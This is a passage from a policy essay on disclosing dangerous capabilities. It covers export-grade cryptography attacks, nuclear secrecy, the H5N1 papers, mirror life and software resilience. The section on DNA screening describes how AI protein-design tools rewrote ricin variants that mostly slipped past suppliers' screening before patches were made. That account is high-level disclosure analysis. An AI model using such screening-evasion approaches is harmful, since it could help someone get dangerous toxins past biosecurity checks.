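Two months later another team announced Logjam, which uses the same trick against Diffie and Hellman's method. Most of the work of finding the secret numbers depends only on the prime p, so an attacker can do it in advance. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent a week doing this work for each of two 512-bit primes. After that, breaking a connection that used either prime took about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular sites, 8.4% of the encrypted ones were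 vulnerable, and 92% of those used one of the two primes.

Adrian and colleagues point out that officials had chosen these key sizes so that only the NSA could break the encryption. After twenty years of advances in computing and mathematics, a university team could break it too. Threatpost later reported that about 1% of servers still supported the export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method. Researchers rather than criminals demonstrated both attacks, and both required a position on the network between user and server. The known harm is therefore years of exposure rather than specific thefts.

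### Designing ciphers in public

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key should need to be secret, since an army can change a key in minutes but may take years to replace a cipher. Kerckhoffs's principle is one source of the belief that there is no security through obscurity. It also explains why publishing a cipher helps defenders, by letting outsiders look for its weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

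Public review added to what was known about the security of the Skipjack cipher. In 1993, a panel of experts invited by the government examined the cipher and found no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it. After the NSA published the design in 1998, academics soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The attack did not break the full cipher, but it showed that the safety margin was much smaller than most designers would want.

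The US standards agency NIST held an open competition to choose the successor to DES. It accepted 15 designs from around the world and invited everyone to attack them. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA later approved this fully public cipher for protecting classified US information.

### Preparing for a computer that does not exist yet

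In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly. Such a computer would also break both RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method. Nobody has built one, though the estimated size needed keeps shrinking. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and in 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million.

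Governments started preparing early. As Adrian and colleagues note, the NSA announced in August 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant ciphers, before a tested standard for them existed. NIST opened another public competition the next year and received 82 submissions. Outsiders broke many of them. One, called SIKE, was based on an idea that had survived more than a decade of work, but in 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had developed its standards in secret, it might have discovered the flaw only after people had installed SIKE.

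NIST published the first three standards for quantum-resistant ciphers in August 2024. Under its draft timetable, NIST would discourage the most common RSA keys after 2030 and forbid them in federal systems after 2035. The NSA expects new equipment for US national security systems to support the quantum-resistant ciphers from January 2027. If everyone keeps to these dates, the adaptation buffer, from the first announcement to the end of the transition, will last 20 years, compared with under five months for Mythos-level hacking.

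At the end of 2026, the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography is well under way but uneven. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it carried already used quantum-resistant key exchange. Browsers update themselves, so a few companies could switch most of their users. The certificates that prove a website's identity are further behind, and so is equipment that nobody updates automatically, such as the hypothetical hospital's X-ray viewer. Delay is risky even before a quantum computer can break today's encryption, because a spy can record encrypted medical records now and read them once one can.

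Old keys are also becoming easier to break with ordinary computers. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agent. He gave so few details at first that Scientific American could report little about his method. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning that breaking it is about as hard as trying 2^74 keys of an ordinary cipher.

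Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. Factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work, by the standard formula for the best known method. Weis said that many organisations with large data centres could now break one. NIST told federal agencies to stop using 1,024-bit keys for signatures after 2013, but some older devices and e-mail systems still depend on them.

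### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Scientists, rather than a government, began nuclear secrecy. In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split releases enough neutrons to cause two more, the number of splits doubles at each step. About 80 doublings split roughly a kilogram of uranium in around a millionth of a second.

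Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was working in New York, saw that nuclear fission could be used to make a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to propose that physicists keep quiet if they found that fission released extra neutrons. Several colleagues in America and Britain were willing. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because American newspapers had already reported some of the results, and in April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible uranium explosive.

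Once a few physicists had refused to withhold their results, the others had little reason to hold back, and Szilard published too. After war broke out, Joliot-Curie's group kept its next results secret, putting them in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences in October 1939. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send sensitive papers to a committee that could delay them. Authors kept the original submission date, so they could still claim credit for a discovery when the paper came out.

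One withheld result may have been important. Enrico Fermi and Szilard found in 1940 that very pure graphite was suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. A German measurement of less pure graphite suggested that it was unsuitable, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since German officials also thought pure graphite would be too expensive and never gave the bomb enough money.

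Stopping publication also revealed that there was something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb article and the uranium bottleneck

After the war, the US Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen with no access to government files. The law's main test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from published sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, fearing that wrongly allowing its publication could lead to nuclear war.

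Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. As with Bernstein, no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. Lack of design knowledge had long since stopped being the main obstacle to building a bomb. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience design a fission bomb from public sources. Experts judged the design workable, but the physicists could not have built it without plutonium.

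Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant because the atoms to be separated behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from the used fuel. International inspectors use 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a rough measure of what a first bomb might take. They can count these materials, seal containers and take samples from factory walls.

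Even so, control has been difficult and imperfect. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that it has involved, among other things, a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Nine countries have the bomb. Many others have enough scientists to build one but have not, partly because of alliances and treaties. Inspectors probably could not have achieved as much if enriched uranium could be downloaded like software.

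### Which case does AI resemble?

| | Cryptography | Nuclear weapons | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was scarce | Expertise, for a few years | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, mostly for training |
| What could be replaced | American products, with foreign ones | Almost nothing | Closed models, with open-weight ones some months later |
| Who held the knowledge | Universities and companies in many countries | At first a small group of physicists, later governments | Companies and researchers in many countries |
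| How visible violations were | Hardly at all | Often visible, through plants, materials and tests | Large training runs partly, copying and private use hardly |

A model whose weights have been published closely resembles encryption software. People can easily send the file across borders, foreign companies offer alternatives, and too many businesses want the technology for a ban to be popular. Reviewing papers would also be harder in AI. The attempt to review cryptography papers worked for a while with fewer than 100 a year, but AI researchers publish far more than any agency could read closely.

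Cryptography is a poor comparison for AI when judging the harm that release can do. A strong cipher mainly protects its user, and the government's loss is that it can read fewer messages, whereas a model that builds exploits can be used directly to attack a hospital. The good outcome of the encryption dispute is therefore poor evidence that releasing every AI capability would turn out as well. FREAK and Logjam are also an inexact precedent for withholding a model. They came from putting weak ciphers into products that people relied on, while withholding a model adds no flaws to software, though it may leave existing ones unfound.

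Before a model is released, AI looks more like the nuclear case. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, and the largest data centres use enough electricity to be easy to spot. But as Toner points out, the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the amount of material needed for a bomb. The theft of model weights is also harder to notice than the theft of plutonium, because the thief takes a copy and the owner still has the original.

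Three authors with ties to Los Alamos, where the US built its first atomic bombs, want a change in defence policy as large as the one that followed the bomb (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*). But they think it currently seems impossible to deny people access to what AI can tell them, partly because no country controls what others release.

Szilard's campaign is a more encouraging precedent for AI. Physicists could agree on secrecy in 1940 because there were few of them, most feared the same enemy, and they could still get credit later. A handful of AI companies could similarly agree to delay a particular capability, but the agreement would last only until a company outside it caught up, as Z.ai did in August 2026.

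The uranium bottleneck also suggests looking for scarce inputs other than the AI model. A hacker needs little more than a computer, so governments have little else to control. But with biological weapons, they can still restrict some materials and equipment after the model has spread.

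## What can disclosure do in biology, where there is often no patch?

A company that makes DNA to order can screen each order with software. If the software misses something dangerous, a programmer can correct it, but nobody can correct the human immune system in the same way. When a virus appears that few people can resist, the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine or a drug, which usually takes years to develop. The Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but Britain still didn't approve the first fully tested one until almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, and most of the world waited longer for a dose.

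A biologist who publishes information about a danger may therefore be telling attackers about a weakness that defenders can't remove for years. Whether publishing is still worthwhile depends on what defenders can do with the information in the meantime. Flu researchers and the US government argued about this for most of a year.

### The two bird flu papers

H5N1 is an influenza virus that mostly infects birds. By the end of 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, but about 60% of those patients had died. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and experts disagreed about whether it ever could.

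In 2011 two laboratories with US government funding found evidence that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September and sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

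The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never recommended this before, and its recommendation was not binding. The editors of *Science* were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

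In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the WHO brought together 22 people in Geneva, most of them flu specialists. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, and doubted that anyone could quickly set up a workable system for sharing the details selectively.

The advisory board met again in late March to consider revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised text made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, and officials had told the board that the findings could help people monitor wild viruses. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result.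 Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he got in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about nine months after the conference.

Supporters of full publication said that health officials could look for the same genetic changes in samples from poultry and act before a pandemic began. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks were also supplying virus samples to foreign laboratories and expected to see the results. Opponents replied that few of those countries could analyse samples quickly enough for the details to help. They also feared that more laboratories would repeat the work once they knew how, and that one of them might have an accident.

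The case for publishing the details was weaker than the case for publishing the conclusion. The conclusion that H5N1 might become able to spread between people was enough to give governments a reason to prepare vaccines, and the board had always been willing to publish it. The details were useful mainly for monitoring, which was patchy, and there was no quick fix. But there was no way to share the details selectively, so withholding them from attackers also meant withholding them from every health laboratory in Asia. No one is known to have misused the papers since, but biological attacks are so rare that this is only weak evidence that publication was safe.

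### Reviewing the experiment before the paper

By the time a journal receives a dangerous paper, the researchers have already done the experiment and probably told some colleagues. So in March 2012, as the board was meeting for the second time, the US government published a policy requiring funding agencies to review risky projects before and during the work. The policy covered 15 microbes and toxins, and seven kinds of dangerous result, such as making a microbe spread more easily.

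The rules have changed several times since. In 2014 the US government paused research that gives new or stronger abilities to influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, a type of work known as "gain-of-function" research (Reason, 2025). It introduced a new framework in 2017 and later wrote a broader policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and which universities had prepared for. But on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), in which he accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

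They took almost eleven months longer than that. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 28 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven ways are nearly the same as in 2012, but the fixed list of agents is gone. Officials now start from the possible consequences of a project, as Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The H5N1 experiments would almost certainly be ineligible for federal money today.

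If a project might fall under the ban but probably does not, an independent body reviews it before the government decides on funding, normally within 90 days. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result has to stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy does much less about publication. It suggests that journals consider extra review for risky papers, and a project's safety plan can require researchers to warn a journal before submitting a risky paper. Decisions about individual papers are largely up to editors, as they were in 2012.

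The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts work done purely on a computer, including the use of AI to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a US list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology without banning it. This leaves the checks on physical materials to catch a dangerous design.

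Privately funded laboratories are only encouraged to follow the policy, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take an act of Congress. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports criticism from scientists on opposite sides. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy anywhere from too loosely to too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. It is too early to tell who is right, because universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The suspension of funding under the 2025 order continues until the new system is running.

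### A zero-day in DNA screening

In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biology. They wanted to know whether AI protein design tools could rewrite a known toxin so that screening programs no longer recognised it. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they generated variants of ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the variants passed the screening. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the toxins.

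At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council, advised Horvitz and his colleagues not to distribute their paper. Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they treated the problem as computer security specialists treat a zero-day. They privately told DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and spent ten months working with them to test the screening programs and develop patches. They delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted the patches.

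The partners tested the programs on a much larger set of designs, more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. An earlier paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives the results before and after the repair:

| | What the programs caught |
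|---|---|
| First test in 2023, ricin variants | Almost nothing |
| Larger test, before the patches | Varied by program, and some were unreliable |
| Larger test, after the patches | On average, 97% of the variants most likely to work |

The first and last rows are not directly comparable because the 97% leaves out designs that, based on computer predictions, probably would not work as toxins. The true rate for working toxins could be higher or lower, and finding out would require making some.

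If the programs miss 3% of the most worrying designs, they flag about 32 for each one that gets through. Those flags help a good deal if suppliers investigate the orders and report suspicious customers, because someone who keeps trying will probably attract attention. Only cancelling the orders helps much less.

The patches made the programs better at recognising disguised versions of known toxins, but a harmful protein with no known relative could still pass, because the programs check for resemblance to proteins already known to be dangerous. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins would be harmful is a significant future challenge.

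*Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025, 706 days after the date on Microsoft's first technical report. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, lists twelve coauthors, including people from DNA suppliers and screening software companies. The embargo lasted nearly eight times as long as Project Zero's usual 90 days. It apparently held, perhaps because far fewer people had to know than with Meltdown and Spectre.

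### Who may see the withheld data

The published paper leaves out data and code that could help someone evade screening. Researchers who want them apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, giving their identity, employer and reason. An expert committee at IBBIS decides whether to approve each request. Before receiving anything, approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

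IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, so a scientist who needs only the summaries does not receive the software. It can release material more widely when the danger has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close.

This is roughly what the advisory board lacked in 2012. Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally accept such an arrangement, and he hopes other fields will copy it.

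Under this arrangement, other scientists can't check the whole study without permission from a private committee, and a researcher at a little-known university may find it harder to prove that her interest is legitimate. Some of the people Microsoft consulted wanted everything published so that others could repeat and extend the work. Once an approved researcher has a copy of the data, IBBIS has to trust her to keep it safe. Still, the arrangement seems a reasonable compromise here, because the makers of screening software, who most needed the details, had received them long before publication.

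### Why checking DNA orders still works when design tools spread

Wittmann and his colleagues used design tools that were open source, so nobody could have recalled them. They instead fixed the screening step between the design and the physical DNA. A design on a computer can't infect or poison anyone, and most people who want to turn one into DNA have to order the DNA from a company or use a machine that makes it.

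IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out that a DNA order reveals what the customer wants and who the customer is. A screening program compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones, and if it finds a match, a specialist decides whether the order makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus, while a customer with no laboratory probably doesn't. The supplier can ask for more information, refuse the order or report the customer.

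DNA screening therefore restricts access to a material rather than to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards do not affect a rival's open-weight model, but a DNA supplier can apply the same check regardless of which model, if any, a customer used.

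Google DeepMind has developed a possible addition called SynthID Bio. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes it as an experimental watermark for AI-designed proteins that does not stop them from working. A supplier that found the mark would know something about where the design came from. The absence of a mark would mean little, though, since people can use design tools that don't add one.

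### Orders that nobody has to check

For years, US suppliers screened nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) begins with government guidance from 2010, which officials revised in 2023 and then made a condition of federal research funding. The May 2025 executive order cancelled that requirement, and the government took 18 months to issue a replacement.

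NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy of 5 November 2026, which requires people who receive federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening programs, which suppliers previously vouched for themselves, and the programs will send flagged orders straight to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must normally refuse any job that an approved program has not cleared. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

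Requiring screening only for federally funded purchases leaves large gaps. A university laboratory with a federal grant must use a certified supplier, but a start-up in the same building with only private investors may buy from anyone. Many suppliers will probably screen both orders, since running two systems is a nuisance, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

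*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes others. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but worries that someone could divide a dangerous order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole. Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace these or buy them back, but they don't have to. She adds that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA at all. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts whether NIST will get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

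Congress could close the largest domestic gap by extending screening to every supplier that sells in the United States. Bills in both chambers would move towards this, and major American DNA companies support legislation that covers the whole market, partly because they now compete with firms that don't pay for screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which scientists and former White House officials signed in June, also calls for mandatory screening.

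An American law would not bind a foreign company with no American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that such a law could still have some effect abroad, since foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to meet the US standard. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

### Repair times, suppliers and the cost of one failure

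The Microsoft case went well because it was unusually similar to a software flaw. It concerned a program, a patch was possible, and a small number of companies could install it. Most dangers in biology lack at least one of these advantages:

| | Flaw in curl | Flaw in DNA screening | Human vulnerability to a new virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the fix | One project's maintainers | Makers of screening programs | Vaccine and drug developers |
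| Time to a first fix | 29 days for the serious flaw of 2026 | Within about ten months | Almost eleven months for Covid-19, usually years |
| Who has to adopt it | A huge number of products and users | DNA suppliers | Most of the population |

The small number of suppliers makes confidential repair easier. Microsoft could work directly with several of the companies that mattered, which the maintainer of a widely used software library can't do. But an attacker looking for DNA needs only one careless supplier, so a company's careful screening protects the public only to the extent that its competitors do the same. A software patch, by contrast, protects the computers of a hospital that installs it even if other hospitals don't.

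This also makes public pressure riskier than it is in software. A published list of DNA companies that don't screen might lead customers to press them to improve, but it would also show attackers where to order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026) want disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily find the weakest supplier. They also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. That would be real progress, but the remaining suppliers could still undermine it. A government inspector with legal power over such a company can deal with it privately.

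The largest difference between biology and software is how much harm one failure can do. Attackers exploit many software flaws every year. These attacks harm people, but defenders learn from them and can usually rebuild the damaged systems. A contagious disease spreads to people who had nothing to do with the original mistake, and the deaths it causes cannot be undone. The WHO has estimated that Covid-19 led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. A small chance that a published detail will help an attacker can therefore outweigh a fairly large chance that it will help a researcher.

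Toxins such as ricin do not spread from person to person, so failing to catch a single order for a toxin would be much less serious than failing to catch one for a pandemic virus. Suppliers and journals can reasonably treat the two differently.

### Warning about mirror life before anyone can make it

When a danger may never have a fix, the best time to warn about it is before it exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published such a warning about mirror life in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages.

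Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The group feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise many of its molecules, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it. If so, it might spread widely.

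Nobody could make such an organism, and the group thought that making one would take at least ten years. It recommended that scientists not try and that funders not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. One of the signatories, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

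Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria might have given a hostile government the idea of making them. But the group had no working method to reveal, and creating a mirror bacterium would have taken many years of difficult research. Silence was also risky, because well-meaning scientists might have continued working towards a mirror cell without realising where the work could lead. The decision was therefore easier than the one over H5N1, where the details described a virus that two laboratories had already made.

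The prediction is uncertain because it rests on what biologists know about immunity and ecology, and they can't safely test it on a real mirror bacterium. Some scientists doubt that such a bacterium could find enough food or escape every natural defence. But the precaution requires giving up fairly little, since the group did not object to work on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs. Asking people to abandon a profitable technology would have been much harder.

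The mirror-life group argued in public, unlike Leo Szilard, who needed his fellow physicists to keep quiet. The group could therefore reach funders and governments as well as the few laboratories able to do the work. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on funding dangerous research. The ban does not cover private or foreign funding, so it still matters whether scientists elsewhere find the warning convincing.

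## What does resilience consist of, and who pays for it?

Scientists had years to warn about mirror life before anyone could make it, but AI models that can help break into a hospital's network already exist, and anyone can download some of them. A few attacks will succeed no matter how well people disclose and repair flaws, so societies also need resilience.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Access restriction acts on the development and spread of the capability. Adaptation acts on the later steps. People can avoid a dangerous use by making it harder or by punishing those who try it. They can also defend against the initial harm or remedy the wider damage.

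Suppose criminals use an open-weight model to attack the hospital with the outdated X-ray viewer. They want to encrypt its patient records and demand a ransom for the key.

| Step | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model searches the hospital's systems for a way in | Avoid: police arrest ransomware gangs, and the hospital takes an old login page off the internet |
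| Initial harm | The criminals take over the viewer and then encrypt the records | Defend: the viewer runs on a separate part of the network |
| Wider damage | Staff can't see test results, and surgeons postpone operations | Remedy: the hospital works on paper and restores its records from a backup |

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. Suppose criminals attack 40 hospitals a year, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $20 million. If better policing halves the number of attacks, better defences halve the success rate and better recovery halves the cost, the loss falls to $2.5 million, an eighth of what it was. But if AI lets criminals launch ten times as many attacks, the loss rises to $25 million. The measures can also fail together, for example if the password that opens patient records also lets criminals delete the backups.

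Defences therefore need regular revision. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society assesses the risks from AI, looks for suitable responses, puts them in place and measures whether they worked, then starts again. They see resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. After reading that open-weight models can now build exploits, the hospital might check which of its machines are most exposed. It could then compare the costs of isolating the viewer and replacing it. If it chose isolation, it could pay testers to try to get from the viewer to the patient records. If they succeeded, the hospital would have to try something else.

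### Protecting software without finding every flaw

The image library's flaw is possible because its maintainer wrote it in C, which lets a program write outside the memory it has reserved. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this. In Rust, the false picture size would normally make the program stop with an error, so an attacker could crash the viewer but not take it over this way. Microsoft and Google have each estimated that about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their main products were memory errors.

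Rewriting all existing C code would be a huge job, but Google got most of the benefit in Android by using memory-safe languages mainly for new code. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google's explanation is that most flaws are in recent code, since people gradually find and fix the older ones. AI may weaken this argument by making it much cheaper to find the flaws that remain in old code, but it may also make that code cheaper to replace. Bengio and colleagues mention a US defence research project, TRACTOR, that aims to translate C into Rust automatically.

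Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw. A browser can open images in a sandbox, a restricted part of the program with no access to the user's files, so the attacker needs another flaw to get out. A hospital can similarly allow its X-ray viewer to contact only the image archive. This can cost more than expected in an old hospital network, where nobody may know which machines depend on each other until a connection stops working.

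Secure defaults protect people who never change their settings. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros (small programs inside Office documents) in files from the internet. The security firm Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about two thirds between October 2021, when Microsoft announced the first of these changes, and June 2022. Many criminals switched to other kinds of file, so total attacks fell by less.

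Automatic updates get patches installed sooner, but they also let one mistake reach everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone treatment. Sending each update to a small group of machines first would catch most such mistakes, though it would briefly delay the update for the rest. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to ship products with secure default settings and, where suitable, to turn on automatic security updates.

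### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Specialists write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do, and then prove mathematically that the program complies. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof.

Formal verification used to be extremely slow. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, an average of 435 lines of code per person-year.

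In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make such proofs much cheaper. It matters little that language models sometimes produce nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and Claude turned these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal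 check.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

For the image library, a proof like this would rule out the missing size check and every similar mistake, found or not, in the tested functions. It would not cover functions that the tests never call. The proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few hospital computers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for one program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. x86 is harder to model, and the work is at an early stage.

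Comparing 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program does not crash. An X-ray viewer that showed a patient someone else's scan without crashing would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such mistakes, which break unwritten rules about how software should behave and rarely set off automated tools. In one case, OpenNET reports, Claude proved something closer to the seL4 result: that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

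Proving more about programs requires someone to write down what each one should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has become the bottleneck now that AI can write the proofs. Another limit is that bugs remain in the code around verified components. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, bugs kept appearing in unverified parts while large verified parts had none. These writers work for companies that sell verification, so they have little reason to understate its value but some reason to stress the work that still requires experts.

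Verified code also has to reach users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists cost, missing tools and lack of adoption as reasons verification is rare, and AI helps least with adoption. The essay recommends that funders who want a lower-risk project choose widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines of code and plan from the start how to get people to use the result.

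### Masks, clean air, early warning and vaccines

Some biological defences also work without anyone knowing the exact threat. A respirator filters out a new virus as well as an old one. Disposable N95 respirators, which remove at least 95% of test particles, cost about a dollar each in bulk, but health workers use them up quickly. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators, with a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, cost about $30 and last for years. A government could buy one for each of ten million essential workers for around $300 million. Reusable respirators are already available, but they muffle speech, need cleaning and have to fit well, so workers have to practise with them before an emergency.

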